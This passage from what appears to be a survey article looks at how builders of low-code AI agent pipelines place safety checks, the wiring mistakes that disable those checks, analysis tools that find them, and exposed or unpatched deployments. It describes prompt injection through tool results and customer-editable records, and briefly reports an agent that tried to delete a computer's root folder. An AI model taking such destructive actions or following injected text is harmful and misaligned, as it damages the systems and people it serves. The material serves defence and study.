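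Default checks can also change after the builder has tested them. AWS automatically updates the models behind its checks and advises customers to keep testing. These updates improve protection without any work from the builder, but they may also cause a check to reject a message it previously allowed.

The best default probably depends on what the builder connects. An assistant with no tools could start with checks on the message and the reply. When the builder adds a tool that returns outside text, the platform could start checking that tool's results, initially in "detect" mode so that false alarms don't interrupt customers. When the builder adds a tool that sends money or messages, the platform could require approval for each call and fail closed until the builder sets narrower rules. Builders could still change these defaults, but they would have to decide to do so when they connected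 the tool.

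## Where builders put checks, and what they understand of the risk

On n8n, no check runs until a builder adds one, so its workflows give some idea of what builders choose to do. Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 of them in what appears to be the largest study of agent pipelines built from blocks. They counted the steps between a language model and an action in the outside world, which isn't the same as counting safety checks.

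### Tracing 6,003 n8n workflows

The workflows came from n8n's public template library, where users share designs for others to copy. Tang and colleagues kept those that used a language model, dropped those with too few working blocks to do anything, and removed exact and near duplicates.

n8n stores each workflow as a text file that lists its blocks, settings and lines. The researchers' program read these files, started at every model block and followed the lines forward for up to six steps. It looked for any block that could affect something outside the workflow, for example by sending an email, posting a message or writing to a database. When it found one, it recorded what lay on the way.

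Some paths went straight from the model to the action. Others passed through a logic step, such as an if/else branch or a parser (a block that sorts the model's text into fixed fields). A few passed through a block where the workflow waits for a person. The program counted a person's approval only when there was strong evidence of it, such as an approval block or the phrase "wait for approval", because words like "review" and "confirm" often just describe the task.

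The program then gave each workflow one label. If at least one path went through a person, it labeled the whole workflow human-approved. If none did but at least one path went through a logic step, it labeled the workflow "logic."

| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share of all 6,003 | Share of the 4,268 that reach an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logic step, but no person | 2,509 | 41.8% | 58.8% |
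| No control step | 1,592 | 26.5% | 37.3% |
| Approval by a person | 167 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% | – |
| No model block the program could trace | 372 | 6.2% | – |

Tang and colleagues give shares of all 6,003 workflows. The last column leaves out the bottom two rows because a workflow that only produces a summary has no action to approve. Of the remaining workflows, 3.9% have an approval step and 37.3% have no controls on what the model sends out.

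The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the program traced their paths correctly, but they give no error rate. If the 200 resembled the full set, only five or six of them had an approval step. The program could be missing approvals that builders set up in unusual ways, such as a chat message to a colleague followed by a wait for any reply.

About 30% of the workflows (1,829) had at least one setting for handling errors. The program worked backwards from each setting to the nearest model, tool or other error handler. It reached a model first from at least one setting in only 684 workflows (11.4% of all workflows). Most of the settings either retry a block or keep the workflow going after an error. Blocks that stop the run made up about 2% of the 5,383 error-handling points.

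These settings help when a service is down, but they aren't safety checks. If the kitchenware shop's agent refunds $600 on a $60 kettle, every block has worked as designed, so there is no error for the settings to handle.

### Why a logic step may check nothing

The 2,509 workflows with a logic step may be less protected than they sound. An if/else fork gets the same label whether it holds refunds above $300 or sends French messages to a different inbox. A parser can check that the refund field contains a number, but not that the number is correct.

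Tang and colleagues describe one of the more careful designs, a workflow for tracking invoices. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, and the workflow turns the image into text. A model picks out the vendor and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the model's formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database of earlier ones. The workflow sends unclear cases to a person on Slack, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

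Tang and colleagues point out that all this checking mainly catches output that is malformed, inconsistent or duplicated. No check compares the model's figures with the original invoice. A forged invoice with consistent numbers and no earlier copy would probably go through without a person seeing it.

Giving each workflow a single label can overstate human approval. In the same design, only unclear invoices reach a person, but the program would label the whole workflow as human-approved if it recognised that approval step. The 3.9% is therefore the share of workflows with approval on at least one path, and the share of actions that a person approves could be much lower.

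The tracing also appears to miss what an agent does through its tools, because the program followed only main-flow lines. The shop's refund tool is connected to the agent by an attachment line. If the assistant replied in a chat window, the pipeline could be counted among the 1,363 workflows with no outside action, even though it pays out money. The paper doesn't count such cases, but it reports 3,435 links between agents and tools, so there could be many.

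Other choices make the designs look worse than they are. Adding a row to the owner's spreadsheet counts as an outside action, just as a payment does. Another of the paper's example workflows writes replies to incoming Gmail messages but saves them as drafts. Someone still has to press "send", but no block on the canvas represents that decision. People also publish templates as demonstrations, and a business that copies one may add an approval step before using it.

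### How an earlier estimate shrank

Researchers previously made a similar estimate for IFTTT ("if this, then that") and had to correct it. IFTTT is an older service that lets people connect apps and household devices with simple rules, such as "if I take a photo, upload it to my album". It has no language model, but its users also join ready-made parts without writing code.

In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues examined 19,323 published IFTTT rules. They labelled each trigger and action by who could find out about it and who could cause it. They counted a rule as potentially unsafe if it passed private information to a wider audience or let a less trusted source set off a more trusted action. For example, one rule published every photo from a phone's camera, so a user who forgot about the rule might later publish a picture of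 a passport.

About half of the rules were potentially unsafe. Rules could also trigger each other without the user intending it. A user with 30 rules would have, on average, at least two that formed a chain.

Surbatovich and colleagues warned that their labels were broad. They couldn't see anyone's settings, so they treated a cloud folder as shared even though its owner might have kept it private.

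Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, examined 743 rules that 28 people had installed. An updated version of the same method flagged 57% of the rules. The team then read the titles users had given their rules and considered what each device could do and who could see the connected files.

Most of the rules the method had flagged turned out not to pose a serious risk. Just over 3% of the rules could realistically leak something harmful, and 8.6% carried a serious risk of someone else setting them off. Together, these make up at most about 12% of the rules, or one in five of those flagged.

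The explanations were mostly mundane. Everyone the team asked about connected cloud files had kept them private. Of the rules an outsider might trigger, 64% only wrote a log entry or notified the user. But Cobb and colleagues also found that many rules recorded family members, friends or neighbours who might not know about it, a risk the method had missed.

The sample was small and unusual, with 27 men and one woman, all from home-automation forums. Still, the same thing would probably happen to the 1,592 n8n workflows with no control step if someone could see what each action does and who it could hurt. Many of these workflows may only send their owner a daily summary.

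I would not expect the n8n figure to shrink as much, though. Cobb and colleagues rated many rules as low-risk because the action had so few possible results. A lamp, for example, can only go on or off, or perhaps change colour. A language model writes free text, and text generation is the main task in 31% of the n8n workflows. Someone who hijacks one of those models could put almost anything into the email or post that follows.

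### The missing count of safety checks

No published dataset appears to count how many agent pipelines contain a safety check, or show where builders place it. Tang and colleagues collected files in which n8n's ready-made Guardrails block would show up, but they grouped it with other AI blocks in one part of the study and with forks and parsers in another, and never reported it separately.

In the study, workflows whose main task is moderation or safety, together with those for code generation and translation, make up less than 2.1% of the total. This is the study's closest figure to a count of safety checks, but it can't be used as one, because a support assistant with a moderation step would still be counted under its main task, such as answering questions.

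The study shows that there is often room for a check. The most common arrangement, found around 27% of model blocks, has one logic block just before the model and another just after it. A builder could check the incoming message in the first block and the reply in the second, but it is unknown how many do.

Someone could get a first answer by checking in the same files whether each Guardrails block gets its text from the user, a tool or the model. This would miss checks in custom code and filters run by the model's provider, and it would count blocks that builders connected wrongly. It would still be much better than having no answer, and Tang and colleagues plan to release their workflow identifiers and scripts.

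There is no set of private pipelines to search, and public templates don't show how many approval steps businesses add to their own pipelines. A business may add more than a template's author would because its own money is at stake, or fewer because no outsider will look at the design.

### Agents written by programmers

People with more training may do better. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the agents wrote software, controlled a browser or acted as a personal assistant. Reviewers read the code, settings, documentation and tests, and recorded what each agent could do and which controls its developers had written.

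Controls were common. For example, 93% of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer had some form of approval or authorisation. This figure is not comparable with the 3.9% for n8n, because it includes projects that only required a program to log in, with no person approving anything. Dai and colleagues also counted a project as having a control if the control appeared anywhere in it for that kind of action, and these projects are whole products, while an n8n template may take only an afternoon to build.

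The gaps are clearer when each power appears next to the control that most directly limits it.

| What the agent can do | Projects | Most direct control | Share of these projects without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use passwords and access keys | 155 | Keeping secrets out of logs and tool results | 36.1% |
| Read and write files | 153 | A sandbox (a closed-off area to work in) | 30.1% |
| Run commands | 148 | A sandbox | 30.4% |
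| Use plug-ins | 144 | An explicit list of plug-ins and their tools | 27.1% |
| Control a browser | 119 | Limits on sites and browser data | 26.9% |

Even where a check existed, it didn't necessarily cover every way an agent could do the same thing. In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent could do similar things by several routes, such as a chat window, a command line and a plug-in. In 123 projects, the reviewers found actions that were checked in one mode but might be reachable through another, such as an automatic mode. Dai and colleagues present these as places to investigate, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

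This could easily happen at the shop. Suppose a programmer adds an approval step to refunds in the customer chat. Six months later, another programmer writes a nightly job that processes returned parcels and calls the payment program directly. The nightly refunds then go out without approval, even though the approval step still works in the chat.

Testing was the weakest area. Ordinary software tests appeared in 137 projects and security tests in 95, but only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. So programmers seem to add many controls but rarely test whether an attack would get past them.

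The study is limited to what is visible in the code, so it could miss protection that a hosting company adds, and a control that looks fine in the code may fail in use. Software helped find the relevant files before people verified them, and the team didn't measure how often reviewers agreed. Smaller and less popular projects could also look quite different.

### What professional developers worry about

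Counting controls doesn't explain why builders leave some out. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different team with an agent product. The developers ranked five risks to their product and, for one that their team had tried to reduce, drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the controls on each side.

They knew a good deal about what could go wrong. Nineteen talked about inaccurate models, whose errors can build up from one step to the next. Ten mentioned that the systems an agent can reach could be attacked or damaged. The security team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything else on the disk.

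Eight worried that an agent would break its own rules. These rules were typically instructions in the prompt, which one developer called "not really constraints". On a visual platform, it is easy to mistake an instruction for a constraint. If the shop's owner types "never refund more than $300" into the agent's instructions, it will look just like the limit in the refund tool, but the model can ignore the instruction.

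The developers chose which risks to fix largely for business reasons. They prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or a client's needs. They were more hesitant about controls that delayed the product, made it less useful or seemed like somebody else's job. Many of the controls they used limited the agent's freedom, and they had no reliable way to tell whether those controls worked.

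These people work for a large company that has an AI ethics board and its own governance software. A shop owner has the same reasons to put off a check but no one in-house to ask about it.

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed 16 interviews with developers, surveyed 86 more and went through 874 entries in a public database of AI incidents. These developers are a little closer to the typical builder because they make software with models that someone else has trained.

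Thirteen of the 16 interviewees were concerned about harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and 14 tested their models for failures. Only seven mentioned filtering the model's inputs and outputs. The survey of 86 developers covered only practices that at least half the interviewees had brought up. Filtering was one person short of that threshold, so the survey has no figure for it.

The developers may also think too little about how people will use their software. Irresponsible or unintended use scored lowest in importance among the survey's eight concerns, yet it played a part in 31% of the incidents. I would give the ranking little weight, because all eight scores fell between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5. The incident database also collects failures that the public notices, so a wrong refund at a small shop would probably never appear in it.

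Gao and colleagues conclude that developers were generally well aware of the risks but often responded inadequately, especially early on, when they were choosing a model. Their interviewees had a median of four years' experience in software engineering, which is more than most people who build pipelines on a visual canvas have.

### What people without technical training can do

Lack of experience seems to matter. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of people who write software with AI assistants, describes habits that participants invented themselves. Some restricted what the assistant could do, some reviewed its changes one at a time, and some asked it about remaining security problems once the program worked. These habits helped, but less experienced participants usually had none.

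Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, tested whether a tool could fill that gap. Their add-on for OpenClaw, the agent from the LivePI tests, scans the agent's settings, gives it extra safety rules and offers step-by-step guides for fixing problems. Ten people with no computing background used the add-on to scan a system, make fixes and scan again.

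All ten completed the scan on their own and fixed at least one problem. Six made all the recommended fixes, and the average scan score rose from 67.75 to 83.30 out of 100. The participants also rated their own knowledge and attitudes before and after:

| Self-rating, from 1 to 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the risks | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| Ability to check their own system | 2.90 | 3.60 |
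| Ability to confirm that a fix worked | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| Confidence in changing settings | 2.40 | 2.90 |
| Average of all eight items | 3.29 | 3.61 |

Risk awareness was the only item that fell. Participants said they had thought they understood the risks fairly well until they worked through the list of problems. If so, the lower score is a good sign, but it also suggests that surveys may be unreliable when they simply ask builders whether they understand security.

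Most of the difficulty was with the written guides. Six of the seven people who said they understood them completed every fix, but none of the three who found them confusing did. If understanding made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Some people may have called the guides confusing because they got stuck, but either way, a warning does little good if the reader can't act on it.

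The study had only ten participants and no comparison group working without the add-on. Zheng and colleagues were also testing their own tool, and a better scan score means better settings, which may not mean fewer successful attacks. Some of the protection is text that, like the owner's typed instruction about refunds, works only if the model follows it. In the team's own trial, the add-on put 146 lines of safety rules into files that the agent reads at the start of each session.

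People who make custom assistants inside ChatGPT, known as custom GPTs, have much the same problem. They write instructions, add files and connect outside services, usually without drawing a diagram. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites a five-month survey of the 10,000 most popular custom GPTs, which found that nearly 90% of their instructions were exposed. A maker who puts a shop's secret discount code in the instructions, along with a rule never to reveal it, risks exposing both to customers.

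That figure describes the assistants, and their makers may or may not have known about the exposure. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) mentions more relevant interviews, in which Ma and colleagues (2025) asked users and makers of custom GPTs how they thought data moved through the GPTs. Those interviews were about privacy, however. It is harder for the shop's owner to picture how the agent can end up following text that a customer typed into an order weeks ago as an instruction.

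Nobody seems to have tested directly whether builders can picture this, though the study would be inexpensive. Researchers could show people a finished canvas with a check on the user's message, ask which pieces of text the check would read, and then ask where they would add another check. Their answers would show better than a self-rating whether builders know what their checks cover.

People who seem careless are sometimes right, so it would also help to ask what could go wrong in each person's pipeline. An owner whose assistant only suggests recipes, for example, gains little from a warning about tool results. Cobb and colleagues found that IFTTT users were generally unworried even after an explanation of the possible harms, and that most of their rules were low-risk.

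Platform designers have to decide how much of this to show the builder. In *Create the Guardrails needed for the No Agents Training Demo*, a plan for the website-building system Drupal, yautja_cetanu wants the person who draws a flow to choose where its guardrails run. Site administrators would handle the advanced settings, and the flow's creator "shouldn't have to think about things they wouldn't intuitively understand".

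Leaving thresholds to an administrator is sensible, since few shop owners could set them well. Deciding where to place checks is harder to hand over, because the administrator may not know that customers can type in an order's notes field. When the owner connects the lookup tool, the platform could ask whether anyone outside the business can write in these records, which an owner could answer without having heard of prompt injection.

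## Wiring mistakes that disable a check, and tools that find them before launch

A check can judge the right text correctly and still have no effect because of how the builder connected it. Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent only proposes refunds, and a separate payment block on the main flow pays them. The owner puts a check between the two that flags any refund above $300. The agent then proposes a $600 refund for the $60 kettle. Here are four ways the payment block can still pay the $600, the last with an approval step in place of the check.

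| Mistake | Route on the canvas | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No block uses the verdict | Agent → check → payment | The check adds "over limit" to the data, but the payment block reads only the order number and the amount |
| A second line skips the check | Agent → check → payment, and agent → payment | The check stops the refund on one line, and the payment block pays it from the other |
| The branches rejoin too early | Check → "Fail" → email to the owner → payment | The owner gets a warning and the customer gets $600 |
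| Approval comes too early | Approval → agent → payment | The owner approves "a refund on order 1042" before the agent has set the amount |

An unused verdict is hard to notice because the log still shows that the check ran and flagged the refund. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a sample workflow for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents in code. According to Microsoft, each step in that framework declares which types of message it can process. One step in the sample sent a decision about jailbreaks, but no later step accepted that type of message, so none acted on the decision. Depending on the other connections, a mistake like this could let a jailbreak through or just stall the run.

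A line that skips the check may be left over from an earlier version. For example, the owner might draw a line from the agent to the payment block, add the check later, and forget to delete the original line. Chen and colleagues found an example workflow in NVIDIA's agent toolkit where a fixed line and a fork both ran when only one should have. Another project had a step for reviewing drafts but returned its final revision without review.

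It is sometimes correct for branches to rejoin. "Pass" and "Fail" can both lead to the block that writes to the customer, since the customer needs an answer either way. The branches must not rejoin before the payment, so anyone looking for this mistake has to know which block does something irreversible.

Approval can also go wrong when every line is correct. In a project called OctoBot, runs shared a slot for storing an ID, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. In the shop, the owner might approve $60 for one customer and release $250 to another.

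### 783 bugs from public issue trackers

Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports that users and developers had posted publicly about 13 open-source frameworks for building agents. After excluding problems caused by settings, the computing environment or model quality, they had 783 workflow bugs, which are mistakes in how the steps connect and work together. Two of the frameworks, Flowise (154 bugs) and Langflow (59), are visual platforms. The study didn't cover n8n or Dify.

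The researchers used 31 of the reports to define six categories of bugs. The shop examples in this table show how each could disable a check.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step never starts, or a loop never ends | The check waits for an input that nobody connected |
| Broken data handoffs | A step sends something the next one can't accept | The jailbreak verdict reaches no later step |
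| Misrouted dispatch | A branch leads to a missing or wrong step | Refunds that fail the check still reach the payment block |
| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite each other's data or read old data | One check's "safe" replaces another's "attack" |
| Unwired subflows | A workflow inside another one lacks an input | The refund rules sit in a second workflow that never receives the amount |
| Role and interrupt violations | A step has powers beyond its role, or approval comes at the wrong moment | The owner approves a refund with no amount |

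About a quarter of the bugs are visible from the diagram of blocks and lines alone. The rest depend on what the steps do. For example, the shop might run two checks side by side, one on the customer's message and one on the order record, and save both verdicts in the same field. The diagram would show both checks connected correctly, but if the field keeps only the latest value, an "attack" verdict on the order record disappears when the message check finishes later and writes "safe".

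These figures don't show how common such bugs are in deployed pipelines. People file an issue report when they notice a problem and know where to report it, so the reports are more likely to come from programmers and to describe failures that produce an error. A shop owner whose check does nothing may never find out. Many of the 783 bugs also have nothing to do with safety, and the study doesn't count how many disabled a check.

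### How APSIS finds a bug without running the workflow

Chen and colleagues built a program called APSIS that looks for these bugs before anyone runs the workflow. It works in three steps:

1. It translates the workflow into a common graph of steps, lines and shared data fields. Each supported framework needs its own translator, but the later steps are the same for all of them.
2. It labels the parts of the graph with what they do. The labels record, for example, whether a step is a fork or a human approval, whether an input is required, and what a shared field does when two steps write to it.
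3. It compares the labelled graph with 12 bug patterns and reports the step, line or field responsible for each match.

The pattern for the two checks in the shop is roughly this:

warn about field c if c keeps only the last value, steps u and v both write to c, and no path leads from u to v or from v to u

The last condition means that neither step has to wait for the other, so either could finish last. Another pattern matches two branches of a fork that lead to the same step. A third matches an approval request that can come before any agent has done any work.

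The team tested APSIS on 135 workflows with known bugs, each paired with its corrected version. A perfect tool would flag every buggy version and none of the corrected ones.

| Method | Buggy workflows flagged | Corrected workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code scanner | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
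| Three language models | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

APSIS found about 113 of the 135 bugs and raised about 11 false alarms, so 91% of its warnings were correct. Without the patterns that rely on labels, it found only half the bugs. The three language models tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) found about as many bugs as APSIS but also flagged roughly half or more of the corrected workflows. Newer models have since overtaken all three and may do better.

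The 91% comes from a test in which half the workflows had a bug. If only 100 in 1,000 workflows had one, APSIS would flag 84 of those and about 72 of the 900 sound ones, so only 54% of its warnings would be correct. The warnings would still be useful, because a builder looks at each one once before launch, whereas false alarms on customers' messages continue for as long as the check runs.

The test also favours APSIS because Chen and colleagues counted a problem as a workflow bug only if the broken workflow differed visibly from the fixed one. The 84% is therefore a share of the bugs that such a program could find in principle.

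Results were more mixed on the two visual platforms, Flowise and Langflow. APSIS found 32 of 37 bugs there, slightly above its overall rate, but wrongly flagged 6 of the 37 corrected versions (16%). Routing mistakes had the highest false alarm rate of the six categories, at 20%, perhaps partly because some branches rejoin harmlessly.

The best evidence for APSIS comes from a separate run on workflows from more than 40 active open-source projects, in which Chen and colleagues found 36 previously unreported bugs. Maintainers fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three. Several of the bugs were in example workflows that developers copy into their own products, so those products may contain the same wiring mistakes.

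### Twelve design rules and a canvas that explains them

APSIS looks for known kinds of bug. Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026), in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, instead wrote twelve rules for what a sound workflow should contain. Four of them would suit the shop well:

- Strong actions must pass through one clear decision point. The researchers' examples are bans and page locks, and a refund would fit too.
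- A step must evaluate outside input before that input can change anything.
- A step that acts under a single authority must have only one source of control. This would catch the leftover line from the agent to the payment block.
- A step that detects a need for human review must lead to a place where the review happens.

The prototype runs in a browser, where users build a workflow on a canvas from ready-made blocks. When the workflow breaks a rule, a panel explains the problem, highlights the affected part and proposes an automatic fix. This could suit a builder without security training much better than a scanner that programmers run from a command line, but the paper reports no test with users.

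The researchers tested the rules on 48 workflows for moderating social media and handling disputes on Wikipedia. Half were correct, and the other 24 had one to three deliberate errors. The program found every error and raised no false alarms. It also gave the right result on 168 variants with the same logic but a different layout, such as one agent's work split between two.

The researchers created the errors by breaking the rules that the program checks, so the perfect score shows that the program applies its rules correctly. They acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the rules cover the mistakes people make in practice. The variants are more informative because they show that rearranging the blocks doesn't hide an error from the program.

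Flandre and colleagues also compared whether ten existing products can verify three things before launch: that the inputs and outputs of connected parts fit together, that agents behave within set limits, and that messages between agents reach the right place without getting stuck.

| Product | Connections fit | Behaviour within limits | Agents coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vellum | Yes | Yes | No |
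| Rivet | Yes | Yes | No |
| LangGraph | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's Claude SDK | No | No | No |
| Google Vertex AI ADK | No | No | No |
| DSPy | No | No | No |
| Microsoft AutoGen | No | No | No |

No product covers all three, and four cover none. Even a product with a "yes" may miss bugs. LangGraph has two yeses, but its own validator passed all 33 buggy LangGraph workflows in the APSIS tests.

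Most of these products are for programmers, and the table leaves out n8n and Copilot Studio. In their text, Flandre and colleagues do mention two of the visual platforms, saying that Dify doesn't directly verify a workflow and that Flowise has neither guardrails nor verification. The claim about guardrails is too strong, because Flowise's documentation describes moderation checks on user input.

### Could the canvas warn about an unchecked tool result?

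The shop's owner would benefit most from a warning such as "The order lookup returns text that customers can edit, and no check reads it before the agent does." Software could probably produce this warning, since researchers have already built most of the parts.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to find a route that avoids human approval. The program removes every approval step from the graph and follows the remaining lines from the start. If it can still reach the refund tool, at least one route has no approval, and the program shows the builder that route. The same method should work for tool results, where the program would remove every check and see whether text from the order lookup can still reach the model.

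That depends on the program recognising the steps correctly. By default, Agentproof identifies approval steps in LangGraph by looking for words such as "human" in their names, so it could miss one called "Ask Maria". A platform that supplies its own approval and check blocks wouldn't need to rely on names, but it would have to treat attachment lines as routes for data.

Tracing outside text also works on a large scale. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied workflows in which agents do jobs such as sorting bug reports on GitHub. Outsiders write those reports and can put instructions in them. The team's program traced text from outsiders through 13,392 workflows and flagged 519 where it reached an agent's prompt, or passed through the model's answer into a later step, without an effective guard.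 The researchers reviewed the flagged workflows manually and judged 496 to be exploitable.

The program also checked whether each guard could work. It found 881 workflows with a risky route and dropped 362 of them because an effective guard blocked the route. It didn't count a guard as effective if it was set to admit everyone or was only an instruction telling the model to ignore attacks. A canvas could apply the same test to the shop's pipeline and not count "never refund more than $300" as a guard if the owner had only typed it into the agent's instructions.

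However, most of those guards control who can start the agent. Software can check whether a list of permitted users includes an outsider. It can't judge a prompt injection classifier from its settings, because they don't show which attacks the classifier will miss.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, builds a more general map of agents written in Python, including their tool results, memory and approval rules. The researchers manually checked 100 of its warnings about text that could influence a sensitive tool, and 73 were real problems. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the program had traced the text's route correctly but misclassified the tool, for example by labeling one that only reads files as dangerous. AgentFlow does not cover low-code agents such as those built in Dify.

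None of these programs reads n8n or Dify workflows, so the shop's owner can't use them today. A similar test would probably be fast enough for a platform to run every time the owner saves the canvas, since APSIS typically takes 0.7 seconds per workflow and the GitHub program averages about 0.05 seconds.

The harder part is knowing who can write the text a tool returns. A platform could assume that outsiders write incoming emails and web pages, but for order records it would have to ask the owner. If the owner answers wrongly, the warning won't appear.

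### A connected check may still be a bad one

A program that reads only the wiring can't distinguish a good check from a useless one. The shop's check might be a short list of forbidden words, or a classifier with its threshold set so high that it never flags anything. Either would satisfy a rule that requires a check between the order lookup and the model. Flandre and colleagues say that their rules don't inspect prompts, and that a workflow can pass all twelve even if its model follows instructions hidden in a document.

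The quickest way to clear a warning is to add any check with its default settings, and an automatic fix might do the same. The cleared warning could then give the owner false confidence. A better message would say that a check is now in place but untested.

Formal proof wouldn't remove this limitation. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) proposes a visual builder that adds a workflow to a shared library only after software has verified a mathematical proof that the workflow meets its stated guarantees. Only workflows without loops qualify, and the proofs treat the decisions of people and AI models as assumptions. In the shop, such a proof could cover the $300 limit but not the agent's decision that a kettle deserves a refund. Morris and colleagues are still developing the proof system and have not yet evaluated it.

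Fan and Ma note that static analysis, which checks a workflow without running it, can't show whether the workflow does what the user wanted. Their workflow-writing software therefore also runs each new workflow on a test case in an isolated copy of Dify.

The shop's owner could do something similar by connecting the payment block to a test account and sending a $600 refund through the route the agent uses. The owner should then look at the test account, because the check may have flagged the refund in its log without stopping the payment.

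## Misconfigured pipelines in use: scans, audits and incidents

Programs such as APSIS look for wiring mistakes before launch. They can't help if a stranger can open the live canvas, because the stranger can delete the check on refunds, raise the $300 limit or run the payment block directly.

Live pipelines have five kinds of fault: the pipeline opens without a login, its access keys are too powerful or too widely shared, its software is out of date, anyone who can send it a message can use its tools, or a safety check is missing or switched off. Researchers know most about logins and software versions, which they can often see from outside, and least about missing safety checks, which are inside the canvas.

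Who has to prevent these faults depends on where the pipeline runs. People who install n8n, Flowise or Langflow on their own servers have to set up the login and install the updates themselves. Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's servers, so the mistakes people make when building with it mostly concern sharing and permissions.

### Canvases that open without a login

In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr describes a scan by the security company Intruder. The Hacker News (2026) published a version of this account in May. The team used public records of website certificates to find hosts whose names suggested AI software, then scanned about a million services on them.

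| Software | Instances found | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise | Over 2,650 | 92 | About 3.5% |
| Langflow | Over 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Ollama (runs language models) | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | About 31% |
| Open WebUI (a chat window for models) | Over 12,000 | 24 | About 0.2% |

Defaults probably explain much of this spread. Marr's team read the source code of some of the projects and found that many required no login after a fresh installation, so visitors went straight into an account that could manage the whole application. Marr also found open n8n instances but gives no count, and has no figures for Dify.

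One open Flowise instance ran a chatbot service for other businesses. Visitors could read its workflows and the list of its stored credentials (passwords and access keys for connected services). Flowise hid the values, but Marr points out that an attacker could still have used the chatbot's tools, which log in with those credentials.

A tool can also be open to the public even if the canvas isn't. In May, Microsoft (2026) reported that 15% of the remote MCP servers visible to its cloud security service let anyone reach sensitive data and functions without a login. Some gave access to ticketing systems, HR systems and private code. If the shop's refund tool were on such a server, a stranger could call it without going through the agent, so any check attached to the agent wouldn't run.

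### Mage AI: a default that attackers used

Microsoft's post also describes a default setting that led to real attacks. Mage AI is an open-source platform for building data and AI pipelines. Its official package for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, put the application on the public internet with no login. Visitors to the web page could run commands through an account that effectively controlled the whole group of machines.

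Microsoft found installations like this in use and saw attackers exploiting them. It reported the problem to Mage AI, which now turns the login on by default. A check on prompts or replies would not have stopped the attackers, because they didn't need to send the model anything.

AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents, also comes without a login. But it isn't on the public internet by default, so strangers can get in only if its owner puts it there. Microsoft still found public copies that displayed the keys for connected AI services in plain text.

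### Old versions with known flaws

The most serious software flaws let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in. That can give the attacker access to everything the pipeline can reach, including its safety checks.

Several organisations have counted n8n servers with known flaws. Censys, which scans the public internet and sells security tools, gives a count from December 2025 in *Critical n8n Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*. Cybersecurity Dive and TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* (2026) both report counts by Shadowserver, a non-profit that does similar scans. Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (2026) reports a later Censys count.

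| Date | Who counted | n8n instances found | Outdated and vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Censys | Not stated | 103,476 (potentially) |
| Early January 2026 | Shadowserver | Over 230,000 | Over 105,000 |
| 11 January 2026 | Shadowserver | Not stated | 59,559 |
| July 2026 | Censys | 113,926 | 76,991 |

The rows don't show a trend, because the counts cover different flaws. Both January counts cover the same flaw, which n8n had fixed on 18 November, about seven weeks before the public warnings.

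Shadowserver's n8n count fell by 43% within days, but part of that drop may come from a change in how Shadowserver counted. Patching alone would have to have been very fast compared with Cleo, a file-transfer product. Hinton cites Censys figures showing that 38.4% of Cleo servers upgraded in a month after a critical flaw was disclosed.

The January flaw was in the part of n8n that receives data from public forms and webhooks (addresses that other programs use to start a workflow). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) advised owners to upgrade, and relayed n8n's suggestion that those who couldn't yet do so restrict or disable public forms and webhooks. If the shop's customers reach the assistant through a public form or webhook, an owner who couldn't upgrade yet would have to take the assistant offline.

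In July, Censys could read the version number on 89% of the n8n servers it found, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw. The typical server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind. Keeping up would mean installing nearly one release a day, which few shop owners would do by hand. Automatic updates or a hosted service would suit most of them better.

### Which flaws have attackers used?

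The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of known software flaws that attackers have used. It added an n8n flaw on 11 March 2026 and set a deadline two weeks later for dealing with it, according to *CVE-2025-68613*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws.

Langflow appears on the list repeatedly:

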